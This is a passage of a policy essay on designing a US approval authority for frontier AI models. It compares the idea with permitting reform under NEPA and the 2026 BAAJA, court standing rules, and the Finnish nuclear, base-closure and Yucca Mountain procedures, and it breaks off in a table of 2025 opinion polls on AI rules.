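Sanders and Casar go much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a pause on advanced AI development until the new agency is running and has a process for reviewing models. Companies building advanced AI would also need a federal charter, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The agency would have expert advisers but would make the decision itself. It could not approve superintelligence, which would stay illegal.

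A single permit also has to bind the rest of the government, or the Commerce Department could use export controls against a model that already had one. Anthropic, whose models the department restricted in June, has circulated a draft bill that addresses this. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and would bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model's development or deployment. That would protect developers from contradictory orders, but nobody else could act if the department overlooked or ignored a danger.

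A single bill in Congress can also need several approvals. The Great American AI Act, the 269-page draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, might have had to go through as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills so that each committee could handle its own subject, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### Whether states keep a veto

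A federal permit would settle little if California could still refuse the same model. Congress can prevent this by making federal rules a ceiling, which no state may exceed. If it makes them a floor instead, states can demand more, and a state could create its own approval requirement and use it to block a model.

No state has such a veto over frontier models today. According to CSIS, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to publish safety plans and meet other duties, and Illinois also requires outside evaluation. None of these laws makes a developer wait for a permit. The argument in Congress is therefore partly about a power that states might want later.

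The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would set a ceiling for some purposes. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, promises one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk, to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that the sponsors' summary names all three states' frontier laws as ones the bill would displace. Trahan's reported rewrite would turn the ceiling into a floor by overriding only weaker state laws. According to Stan, the draft that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have been negotiating would also override state AI laws.

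One argument for a ceiling is that developers usually release a model to the whole country at once, so a refusal in one large state could block the release everywhere. If ten states each ran an independent review with a 98% chance of approval, a model would have an 82% chance of passing them all. The strictest state would in effect set national policy, and voters elsewhere would have no say.

States are also the backup if the federal authority fails. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could displace state laws quickly, but the federal testing methods and qualified assessors meant to replace them would take years to develop. In the meantime, neither level of government would be doing the job. Senators have been wary of broad federal limits on state law before. In July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according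 to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The main disagreement is over how good the federal law has to be before states give way. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", and its own draft would override some of California's rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. One solution would be to displace a state's rules only for models that the federal authority has reviewed, so that federal officials could not create a gap in the rules by doing nothing.

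### Other countries

An American authority's decision would not bind other countries. The European Commission could restrict a model the authority had approved, and a Chinese developer could publish one it had refused to approve. The Center for American Progress counts two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, among those developing frontier models.

The earlier arithmetic applies in reverse to a dangerous model, because one permissive country is enough for it to be released. If five countries could each build it and each had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is again 59%. The decisions would not be independent, since a country might follow another's refusal or see it as a chance to get ahead. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent release by a permissive country, but Trump told the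 UN General Assembly in September that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News.

Separate national authorities can also correct each other's mistakes. In March 2019, after the second of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in total, Chinese and European regulators grounded the plane before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did. The FAA had certified the plane and delegated much of the checking to Boeing. A foreign AI regulator could likewise suspend a model that an American authority had wrongly approved, provided it ran its own tests.

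### The danger of a sole decision-maker

Boeing's case is an example of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. An AI authority would depend on a handful of frontier developers for information and perhaps for staff, and each of them would know whom to lobby.

The Center for American Progress is more worried about the White House. It imagines a president blocking one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps one in which he or his family has invested. Officials could also secretly require a company to change what its model tells people about politics before they approve its release. The think tank cites the administration's efforts to punish critics and its attempt to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a legal fight. It does not want "this president, or any president" to have sole control over releases.

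Splitting the decision among more agencies would not necessarily help. The NSA and the Commerce Department both answer to the president, so a president who wanted to punish a company could use either. More agencies can even make extortion worse. In *Corruption* (1993), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that when an applicant needs permits from several officials who act separately, each demands a bribe without considering that the total may make the applicant give up. A single corrupt official would demand less in total, because he would get nothing if the applicant gave up. This reasoning does not apply to an official who wants to destroy a rival's company rather than collect bribes from it.

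A multi-member authority divides power among people instead of agencies. The board in Warner's July bill has some good protections. Its members elect the chair, who serves at most one two-year term, and any member who breaks the conflict-of-interest policy loses the seat, according to the U.S. Senate text. When a seat becomes vacant, the chair nominates a replacement from the same category of stakeholders and the other members vote. This keeps the president out of replacements, but it could let a captured board choose its own successors.

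Fixed terms protect board members only if the president can't dismiss them. Trump fired two members of independent boards, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court let him keep them out of their jobs while they sued. The next month he fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Members of an AI board would know they could face the same pressure.

Published criteria make favouritism easier to see, because a refused company can compare its model with one that passed. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, so companies cannot make that comparison. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The government reasonably worries that developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen, or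 that attackers would learn something from a published test. But it could publish the level of danger that leads to refusal and keep the test questions secret. New York's standard conditions suggest that clear criteria would also speed up decisions.

No list of criteria removes all judgment, so the authority would also have to give written reasons. Officials can invent respectable reasons for a political decision, but a court can reject a false explanation. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, appeared contrived. Approvals need reasons as much as refusals do, because a president could favour a friend's company by having its model approved.

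An authority's stated reasons constrain it only if someone outside it can test them. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties complained about the June export controls and that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued over them. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to revisit the matter. It is unclear whether the lawsuit affected that decision. Anthropic's draft would require the department to win a court order before it could halt a model. That is a stronger safeguard against retaliation, but it makes a judge the final decision-maker in an emergency, and it would not stop an official from letting a friend's dangerous model go ahead.

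The think tank also suggests that Congress might override decisions. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed to overrule him. An override is therefore weakest when the president is behind the abuse. Congress could do better by making restrictions expire after a fixed period unless it votes to extend them, though a dangerous model would then go back on the market whenever Congress was deadlocked.

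## Limits on lawsuits and on reopening decisions

A court can undo an authority's decision years later, even if the authority had sole power over the matter and decided on time. Permitting reformers therefore want to limit judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful. A legislature can limit who may sue, how long they have to do so, which objections they may raise and which court hears the case. It can also limit how closely judges examine the decision and what they may order. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Donald Trump signed in December 2026, imposes all these limits on lawsuits under NEPA.

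### A lawsuit, step by step

Two law firms' guides, Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) and Foley & Lardner's *Congress Passes BAAJA* (2026), describe the new limits.

| Step | Before the Act | Under the Act, for NEPA claims |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Anyone who could show a concrete injury | Commenters who allege a "direct harm" |
| By when | Six years | 150 days after the authorization becomes public |
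| On which objections | Generally, those that someone had raised with the agency | Those the challenger raised in detailed comments |
| In which court | Usually a district court, then a court of appeals | A court of appeals from the start |
| How closely the court looks | "Substantial deference" to the agency, since a 2025 ruling | The same, now written into the statute |
| What the court may order | Correction, cancellation of the approval, or a halt to the project | Correction only, while the approval stays in force |

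The shorter time limit may not prevent many lawsuits, because opponents usually sue early to have a judge stop construction before it starts. But the six-year limit left lenders unsure whether a project was safe to finance, according to Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026).

The rule on comments stops opponents from saving their best argument for court and gives the agency a chance to fix the problem before they sue. It also forces opponents to hire lawyers and experts much earlier. Greenberg Traurig points out that the Act does not require agencies to publish a draft impact statement for comment, and opponents can't object in detail to an analysis they haven't seen. The bill as introduced applied the rule only where the agency had circulated a statement for comment, according to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting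 Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review*.

Filing directly in a court of appeals removes a round of litigation. The case goes to the court for the region where the project is, or to the D.C. Circuit if the project has no physical location.

Britain has instead reduced the number of times opponents of a nationally important project can seek permission to sue. They already had only six weeks to sue, and they need a judge's permission to proceed. They could previously ask for it three times: in writing, at a High Court hearing and at the Court of Appeal. The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 abolishes the written stage. If the High Court judge finds the case "totally without merit", the opponents cannot ask the Court of Appeal either. This is much milder than the American Act, because a challenger with a good case loses almost nothing and a judge can still cancel an unlawful approval.

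The most drastic change limits what a court may order. If an American court finds that an agency broke NEPA, it must now send the decision back to the agency with instructions and a schedule of at most 180 days, and the builder can continue meanwhile. A judge can temporarily halt the project only if the project probably breaks another federal law. Cox, Castle & Nicholson expects opponents to turn to laws such as the Endangered Species Act, which this limit does not cover.

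Some permitting reformers think this goes too far. In *The Fall of Permitting Reform*, McCarthy criticised similar limits in the House's SPEED Act, warning that compliance with NEPA could become optional if courts could not stop a project. She wants the public to have "a voice, not a veto", with a narrow role for judges and perhaps a single court for all NEPA cases. Her worry seems to apply to the new Act too, since a builder could finish much of a project before the agency had studied the harm it overlooked.

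### The Seven County ruling

The Supreme Court had already told judges to defer to agencies in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (29 May 2025). Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry waxy crude oil out of the Uinta Basin, mostly to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, approved it in 2021 after writing a 637-page impact statement and another 3,000 pages of appendices.

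Eagle County, in Colorado, and the Center for Biological Diversity sued, arguing that the board should also have studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil more than 1,000 miles away. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, the D.C. Circuit agreed about the refining because the board could have prevented the resulting emissions by rejecting the railway.

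The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by 8 votes to 0. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, which four other justices joined, held that courts must give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of a review. It also held that NEPA did not require the board to study other projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. He added that even a flawed review does not always justify cancelling the approval. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no legal power to refuse a railway over what its customers might do with the oil.

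Lawyers disagree about how much of the ruling was new. Mondaq's article says little of it was, while Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the court clarified the old standard or announced a new one. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) found lower courts consistently deferring to agencies on their methods, the alternatives they considered and the level of detail. *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts have extended the ruling to the shorter environmental assessments. The D.C. Circuit wrote in one pipeline case that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", in a passage quoted by ACOEL, a society of environmental lawyers.

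The statistics are less conclusive. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 13 appeals rulings in 2025 that came after Seven County. Agencies won 12 outright and part of the other. But the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permitting, found that agencies had won about 80% of appeals from 2013 to 2022. At that rate, they would win at least 12 of 13 cases about 23% of the time by chance. Agencies have also won every federal appeal so far in 2026, according to IAIA's *Recent U.S. Case Law 2026* (2026), which makes chance a less likely explanation.

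Agencies' win rates could also hide part of the effect. Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Reassess NEPA Strategy After String Of Court Losses* (2025) reports that environmental groups have become more cautious about which cases they bring. If they drop their weakest cases, agencies will win a smaller share of the rest. A court win is also useful only if somebody then builds the project, and *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that cautious businesses have left the ruling's effect on development untested.

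The rule about separate projects would fit AI badly, because many of the worst harms from a model would come from people who use it months later and far from its developer. An AI law that copied the rule could let a regulator approve a model without considering those harms, so the law should explicitly require the regulator to consider foreseeable misuse.

### How much lawsuits delay projects

The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) is the main source for the claim that lawsuits cause long delays. It covers 387 appeals cases, in which an average of 4.2 years passed between the environmental review or permit and the end of the appeal. The institute put the average delay to energy projects at 3.9 years, even though agencies won 71% of those cases. It concluded that opponents' lawsuits mostly serve to delay projects.

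In *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, however, legal scholars Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that opponents used federal environmental law to sue over only 21 wind and eight solar projects from 2010 to 2021. They think most delays come from causes other than lawsuits, such as a shortage of staff. For example, federal offices applying the same law to oil and gas drilling permits took an average of 37 days in Anchorage, Alaska, and more than 300 in Buffalo, Wyoming.

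Much of the disagreement comes from which projects each side counts. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson's *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2023) covered only projects that needed a full impact statement, and found far more lawsuits.

| What the researchers counted | Share that opponents sued over |
|---|---|
| All decisions under NEPA (cited by Adelman and colleagues) | About 0.2%, or 1 in 450 |
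| All large solar projects (Adelman and colleagues) | Less than 1% |
| All large wind projects (Adelman and colleagues) | About 3% |
| Energy and transport projects with a full impact statement (Bennon and Wilson) | 28% |
| Solar projects with a full impact statement (Bennon and Wilson) | Nearly two-thirds |

Most solar projects are on private land and need no federal review, so opponents have no federal decision to challenge. The few that need a full impact statement are often in places where a lawsuit is likely, such as deserts with rare species.

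The Breakthrough figures have a similar problem because they come from a study of appeals, which leaves out all the cases that ended sooner. Opponents file more than 100 NEPA cases a year, according to Holland & Hart's *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026), but the appeals courts have decided only 18 to 35 a year since 2017, according to NAEP.

A lawsuit also doesn't necessarily delay a project for as long as the case lasts. Adelman and colleagues object that the institute did not check whether judges had stopped work during the cases. The Dakota Access oil pipeline, for example, kept operating after a court found that the government had broken NEPA by letting it cross federal land, and cancelled the permission. A developer may still choose to wait for the ruling, particularly if its lender insists.

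The average delay from lawsuits can support either side, depending on which projects are counted. If lawsuits delay one decision in 450 by 4.2 years, the average delay across all decisions is about three days. If opponents sue over 28% of large projects and delay each of those by 18 months, the average delay across large projects is about five months. Neither figure includes the time agencies spend making reviews lawsuit-proof, or the projects that companies never propose.

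Lawsuits therefore seem to be a minor cause of delay overall but a serious one for the largest, most disputed projects. Frontier AI models would probably resemble those projects, because a handful of developers would submit a few applications a year, and well-funded groups would have strong reasons to fight almost every decision.

### When the government changes its mind

An approval also has to bind the government that issued it, because developers cannot rely on a permit that the same administration or the next one can revoke at will. In 2025 the Trump administration ordered work to stop on Empire Wind and Revolution Wind, two offshore wind farms that already had federal approval.

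The 2026 Act generally bars agencies from revoking, suspending or reopening the permits of a fully authorised project. It protects permits in effect on or after 6 November 2026. National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* lists six exceptions:

- a court order
- a serious breach of the permit or the law
- fraud or concealment in getting the permit
- urgent harm, shown by new information
- a request from the permit holder
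- action under "any applicable law or regulation".

The agency has to prove that an exception applies. If it can't, the company gets its permit back, along with legal fees and the costs of the delay. If the agency acted in bad faith, the company also receives 25% to 50% of what it has spent on development and construction.

The last exception is so broad that it could make the rest pointless. Cox, Castle & Nicholson reports that critics fear an administration hostile to renewable energy could simply cite its existing powers, and calls the protection "meaningful but untested".

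A version for AI would need a different exception for harm. Under the Act, the harm must be "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate". Suppose that four months after a model's release, researchers find a prompting method that makes it much better at designing a dangerous virus. The regulator could not say who would use the method, or when. A court might well decide that the harm was neither immediate nor specific, even if the danger was grave.

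The requirement for new information is much more suitable. It lets a regulator respond to a discovery but prevents a new president from revoking an approval just because he dislikes the company. American drug law works roughly this way. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, after notice and a hearing, if new evidence means the drug is no longer shown to be safe. If the hazard is imminent, the government can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

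Compensation is harder to justify for AI. It makes sense for a wind farm, which is worthless if nobody may run it. But an AI developer can often return a model to the market after adding safeguards or restricting who uses it. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a small risk of having to repay half that might make officials hesitate when they should act.

Developers still need some protection. Businesses build products on advanced AI models, and the export controls on Mythos and Fable showed how suddenly officials can make one unavailable. An AI law could protect developers by limiting the reasons for revoking an approval, while letting the regulator act quickly when it has a valid reason.

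### Two kinds of AI lawsuit

A developer may sue to overturn an authority's refusal to approve a model, and members of the public may sue to stop the release of a model the authority has approved. The first kind of lawsuit can correct wrong refusals and the second wrong approvals, so a law that allows only one kind will leave more of the other error uncorrected.

Suppose an authority wrongly refuses eight safe models and wrongly approves two dangerous ones. If someone challenges each of these decisions, courts overturn half.

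| Who may sue | Wrong refusals that remain | Wrong approvals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 2 |
| Developers only | 4 | 2 |
| The public only | 8 | 1 |
| Both | 4 | 1 |

Real courts would also overturn some correct decisions. They would mostly check whether the authority had followed the law, so they could miss a dangerous model approved through the proper procedure. The effect of lawsuits on officials may matter more than the rulings, because an official who expects to be sued after every refusal, and never after an approval, has a reason to approve.

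Even limits that apply equally to both sides can favour developers. If a court cancels a refusal, the developer still has no permit, so the model stays off the market until the authority decides again. But if a court cancels an approval, the developer has to withdraw the model. A ban on cancelling decisions, like the one in the 2026 Act, would therefore do developers little harm and take away the public's main remedy. The model could stay in use for the 180 days the authority had to correct its mistake, and by then the developer might have a successor ready. If the developer had published the weights, the correction could not recall them.

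Congress could defend this limit for NEPA because NEPA only requires an agency to study a project's effects. A flaw in the study doesn't show that the project is harmful or that the agency had to refuse it. A frontier model's approval would be based on its safety assessment, so if the assessment is unsound, the authority has no good basis for letting people use the model. Leaving an approval in force makes sense if the authority forgot to publish a notice, but not if it relied on a broken test. American courts normally weigh the seriousness of the mistake against the disruption of cancelling the decision, and an AI law could leave them free to do that.

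A short time limit also favours developers, because they hear about a refusal immediately, while the public may not learn that a model is dangerous until after 150 days. But a lawsuit is a poor way to deal with new evidence, because a court normally judges a decision on the evidence the authority had at the time. The law could keep the time limit and let anyone bring new evidence to the authority, which would have to answer by a set date.

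There is a good case for limiting lawsuits by the public. If opponents challenged every approval and each model had to wait for the outcome, a lawsuit could outlast the model's useful life and amount to a refusal, whatever the verdict. Similarly, if a developer sued over a refusal and a judge let it release the model during the case, a later ruling for the authority might have no effect. In both kinds of lawsuit, the rule on whether a model can be released during the case could matter more than the verdict.

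The 2026 Act also favours developers by giving project sponsors new grounds to sue while restricting opponents' lawsuits. Sponsors can sue over missed deadlines and revoked permits, and energy companies can sue over a pattern of unfair treatment of their kind of project. A company that wins an unfair-treatment suit can recover 50% to 100% of the project's expected construction cost. An AI law with similar provisions would make refusals much riskier for officials than approvals.

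The AI proposals in Congress so far mainly protect developers. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, but Stan mentions no equivalent right for the public.

The draft's structure might rule out most public lawsuits anyway. The government could block a model, but a developer might not need approval to release one. If officials did nothing, the public would have no approval to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. A law that required approval before release would avoid this problem, because each release would need a decision that someone could challenge in court.

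### Who could challenge an approval

The Constitution requires anyone who sues in federal court to have standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A developer whose model is refused can easily show that the decision harms it, but members of the public would find this much harder because a fear that everyone shares is rarely enough.

The closest precedent is *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors who opposed abortion sued the FDA for making the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the case because the doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug and could not show that the FDA's decision had injured them. Someone who fears what strangers might do with an AI model would have the same difficulty showing injury.

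A hospital would have a stronger claim, but only after hackers had used the model to attack it. A rival developer might be able to show that it would lose sales, so the easiest challenger to find could be the one least interested in safety. But a judge might rule that Congress did not pass a safety law to protect rivals' sales. Copying the 2026 Act's requirement of "direct harm" would leave even fewer people able to sue.

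British courts ask only that challengers have a "sufficient interest" in the matter, which campaign groups can often show. Congress cannot remove the stricter American standing requirement, because it is constitutional, but the requirement applies only to courts. Congress could therefore let anyone with a serious objection appeal to a board inside the government, which would need its own deadline so that applications did not stall there too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already hears challenges to its environmental reviews in its own proceedings before they reach a court, although the 2026 Act may require it to stop, according to the National Law Review.

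### Secret evidence and national security

Much of the evidence about a frontier model could be secret. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, and a developer would not want its competitors to see how its model works. A challenger who can't see the evidence would have trouble showing that the authority misread it.

Companies have some procedural protection. In 2012 Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, because the order took away its property. The court could not review the president's judgment that the projects threatened national security. An AI developer might be able to make the same argument if the government withdrew a model it was already selling. The argument would be less certain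 to succeed if the government refused to approve a new model.

Members of the public have no such property at stake, and secrecy can also keep them out of court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and campaigners challenged a surveillance law but could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications, partly because its targets were secret. The Supreme Court ruled that they had no standing to sue.

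Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security and technical questions. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. But Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* cites a lawyer who thinks the ruling left room for deference on highly technical decisions. If a developer claimed that the law didn't cover its model, the court would therefore interpret the law itself, but it would probably defer to the agency if someone claimed that the safety tests were inadequate.

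The TikTok case shows that courts can quickly decide a dispute over technology and national security. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The law required any challenge to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit and gave the company 165 days to sue. TikTok sued in May 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the law about eight months later, in January 2025. The government submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but both courts decided the case without relying on it.

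A court reviewing an AI model might not be able to ignore secret evidence, because the case could depend entirely on the test results. In cases involving secret evidence, Britain appoints special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the material and argue for the person who isn't allowed to see it. Since 2015, the American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to call on outside lawyers with clearances. An AI law could provide similar lawyers for both developers and members of the public, although they would need enough technical help to tell a good safety test from a bad one.

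## Asking the public once, at the start

Limits on lawsuits make it harder for people to fight a project after an authority has approved it. Permitting reformers reply that the public should have its say earlier, by settling the rules or the overall plan. The authority would then approve every project that complies, without reopening the question of whether the public wants it. The Superintelligence Statement also demands consent in advance when it calls for "strong public buy-in."

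### Settling the rules first

In housing, by-right approval means that an official checks a proposed building against published standards, such as a height limit, and must approve it if it meets them, without a hearing on whether neighbours want it. California's SB 35, passed in 2017, requires this for many apartment projects in cities that have fallen behind on their housing targets, provided the developer includes enough affordable homes and follows certain labour rules. Cities have 90 days to decide on projects of up to 150 homes and 180 days on larger ones. Residents can still influence what gets built, mostly when the city revises its housing plan, usually every eight years.

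The urban planning researcher Michael Manville and his colleagues found that by-right apartment projects in Los Angeles got their permits 28% faster than comparable projects that needed discretionary approval. They adjusted for size and location, but developers choose which route to take, so some of the gap may still be due to simpler projects taking the by-right route.

Programmatic reviews, the broad reviews that agencies can write under NEPA, do something similar. In 2012 the Interior Department finished one for solar power in six southwestern states and marked out zones where it wanted solar farms. Three years later it approved three projects in one of those zones, Dry Lake in Nevada, in about ten months. The permitting bill that senators introduced in September 2026 would have let agencies rely on such a review for ten years instead of five without looking at it again, unless there were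 "substantial new circumstances or information", according to National Law Review. A study of a desert could plausibly stay valid for ten years, but the time horizon of AI would double 30 times in that period at the four-month rate, so the exception would apply to a review of AI almost at once.

Reformers also argue that the people who take part late, in fights over single projects, don't represent the public. Liscow writes that small, well-off groups can thwart "the broader democratic will" even after an agency has done extensive analysis and made concessions. He thinks communities need lawsuits less than they did in the 1960s, because they are now much better organised to resist harmful projects through ordinary politics.

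The best evidence for his view comes from housing. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer, political scientists at Boston University, studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston. Older people, men and homeowners were overrepresented among the speakers, and only about 15% of speakers supported the housing under discussion. Yet in a 2010 referendum, most voters in the same places chose to keep the state's affordable housing law.

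Those figures may instead reflect that people favour affordable housing until somebody proposes it next door. This is the main objection to early consent. Most residents ignore a zoning plan or a regional review because they can't tell how it will affect them, and by the time they can, they have missed their chance to object. German officials presented their plan for Stuttgart 21, a new underground railway station, in 1994 and consulted on it for years, but mass protests began only around 2010, when construction started. The state then held a referendum, in which nearly 59% voted to keep its share of the funding, though by then cancelling the project would have been expensive.

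### Three procedures that end in a vote

Finland and the United States have designed procedures that force elected politicians to settle disputed questions. Finland's procedure covers nuclear plants, and the American ones cover the closure of military bases and the burial of nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

| | Finnish nuclear plants | US base closures | Yucca Mountain |
|---|---|---|---|
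| Who proposes | A company | The Defense Secretary, then an independent commission | The Energy Secretary, then the president |
| Who can refuse before the final stage | The host municipality or the government | The president | Nevada, within 60 days |
| Final stage | Parliament accepts or rejects the government's approval | Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list | Congress has 90 days of session to override Nevada |
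| If the last body does nothing | No plant | The bases close | Nevada's refusal stands |

Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, a company that wanted to build a nuclear plant first asked the government for a decision-in-principle, a ruling on whether the plant was in line with "the overall good of society". The radiation safety authority gave a preliminary opinion, and the municipality held a hearing. If the municipal council said no, the government had to refuse. If the government approved the plant, Parliament could uphold or reject the approval but could not amend it. The company then needed a construction licence and an operating licence, for which the safety authority examined the detailed design. The political decision therefore came before the detailed safety review and before the company had spent heavily on the plant.

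Parliament rejected a fifth reactor by 107 votes to 90 in 1993 and approved one by 107 to 92 in 2002. In 2001 it approved an underground store for nuclear waste by 159 to 3, after the council of Eurajoki, the host municipality, had voted 20 to 7 in favour. In 2010 the government refused one company's reactor, and Parliament approved two others.

No later Parliament reversed these approvals, although not all of them led to a working plant. The reactor approved in 2002 began regular production in 2023, about 14 years late, because of construction problems. Neither of the reactors approved in 2010 was built. One company didn't apply for a construction licence in time, so its approval expired. The other cancelled its contract with a Russian supplier after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

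The base-closure procedure dealt with a different problem. Most members of Congress agreed that the country had too many military bases, but each would fight to save the ones at home, and the Defense Department closed hardly any major bases between 1977 and 1988. Under a 1990 law, the Defense Secretary drew up a list using published criteria. An independent commission held public hearings and could change the list if the Secretary had departed substantially from the criteria. The president could accept the list or return it, but could not choose individual bases from it. Once he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list. Members had agreed to these rules before they knew whose bases would be on the list.

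Congress never rejected a list. In the most recent round, in 2005, the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the list. The lists also survived in court. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to review the president's decision to accept a list that closed the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard.

Bill Clinton partly got around the 1995 list by promising to keep jobs at two large air bases, in California and Texas, through private contractors on the same sites. Members of Congress from other states felt cheated. The 2005 round then cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $21 billion. The individual decisions stood, but Congress has refused to agree to another round, though the Pentagon has asked several times.

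Yucca Mountain is the clearest case of politicians making a decision on time and then failing to carry it out. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 told the Energy Department to compare several burial sites, but in 1987 Congress ordered it to study only the one in Nevada. President George W. Bush recommended the site in February 2002. Nevada's governor vetoed it in April, as the Act allowed. The House overrode him in May by 306 votes to 117, and the Senate did the same in July, five months after Bush's recommendation, under special rules that prevented a filibuster.

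The Energy Department was supposed to apply for a licence within 90 days, but took almost six years. By then a Nevada senator, Harry Reid, led the Senate majority. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress stopped funding the project. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume its review, but the commission had only about $11 million left for it. Its staff finished their safety evaluation in 2015, but the licensing hearings have not resumed. No waste has gone to Yucca Mountain, and the government has paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to take their waste.

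Eurajoki could have refused its waste store and nobody could have overruled it, so its agreement left no defeated government to carry on the fight. Nevada, which was overruled, had every reason to keep fighting. The comparison is imperfect because Eurajoki already had nuclear reactors and collected taxes on them. It also depends on whom one counts as local. Officials in Nye County, where Yucca Mountain is, have supported finishing the licence review, so the site arguably had the county's consent but not the state's. Liscow concedes that it is unclear how to balance local, regional, state and national goals when deciding what "the public" wants.

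### What carries over to AI

A local veto would make little sense for an AI model, because the people harmed by the model may live nowhere near the computers that run it. American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres in November 2026 and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Voters were mostly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so a town may reject a data centre even if its residents are happy with the models. Towns may also accept data centres because they hope for the tax revenue.

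The base-closure default is also unsuitable, because Congress's failure to object within 45 days is hardly "strong public buy-in." The default was useful for base closures because it spared members of Congress, who each had a base to protect, from voting for them. Finland's rule, which required elected representatives to vote yes, is much closer to what the signatories seem to want.

Yucca Mountain should worry supporters of a ban on superintelligence most. A later government could stop paying the inspectors who enforce the ban, just as Congress stopped paying for the licence review. An approval would be harder to undermine this way, because a developer doesn't need public money to release a model.

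### Making public buy-in decidable

A law that made approval depend on public buy-in would have to specify the wording of the question. Three polls from 2025 show how much the wording matters. YouGov surveyed British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank. Tegmark took his 95% figure from the third poll, by the Future of Life Institute.

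| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, January, 2,344 British adults | A law making developers prove that AI is safe before release | 87% in favour |
| The same YouGov poll | A ban on developing AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Gallup, April and May, 3,128 US adults | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or going as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
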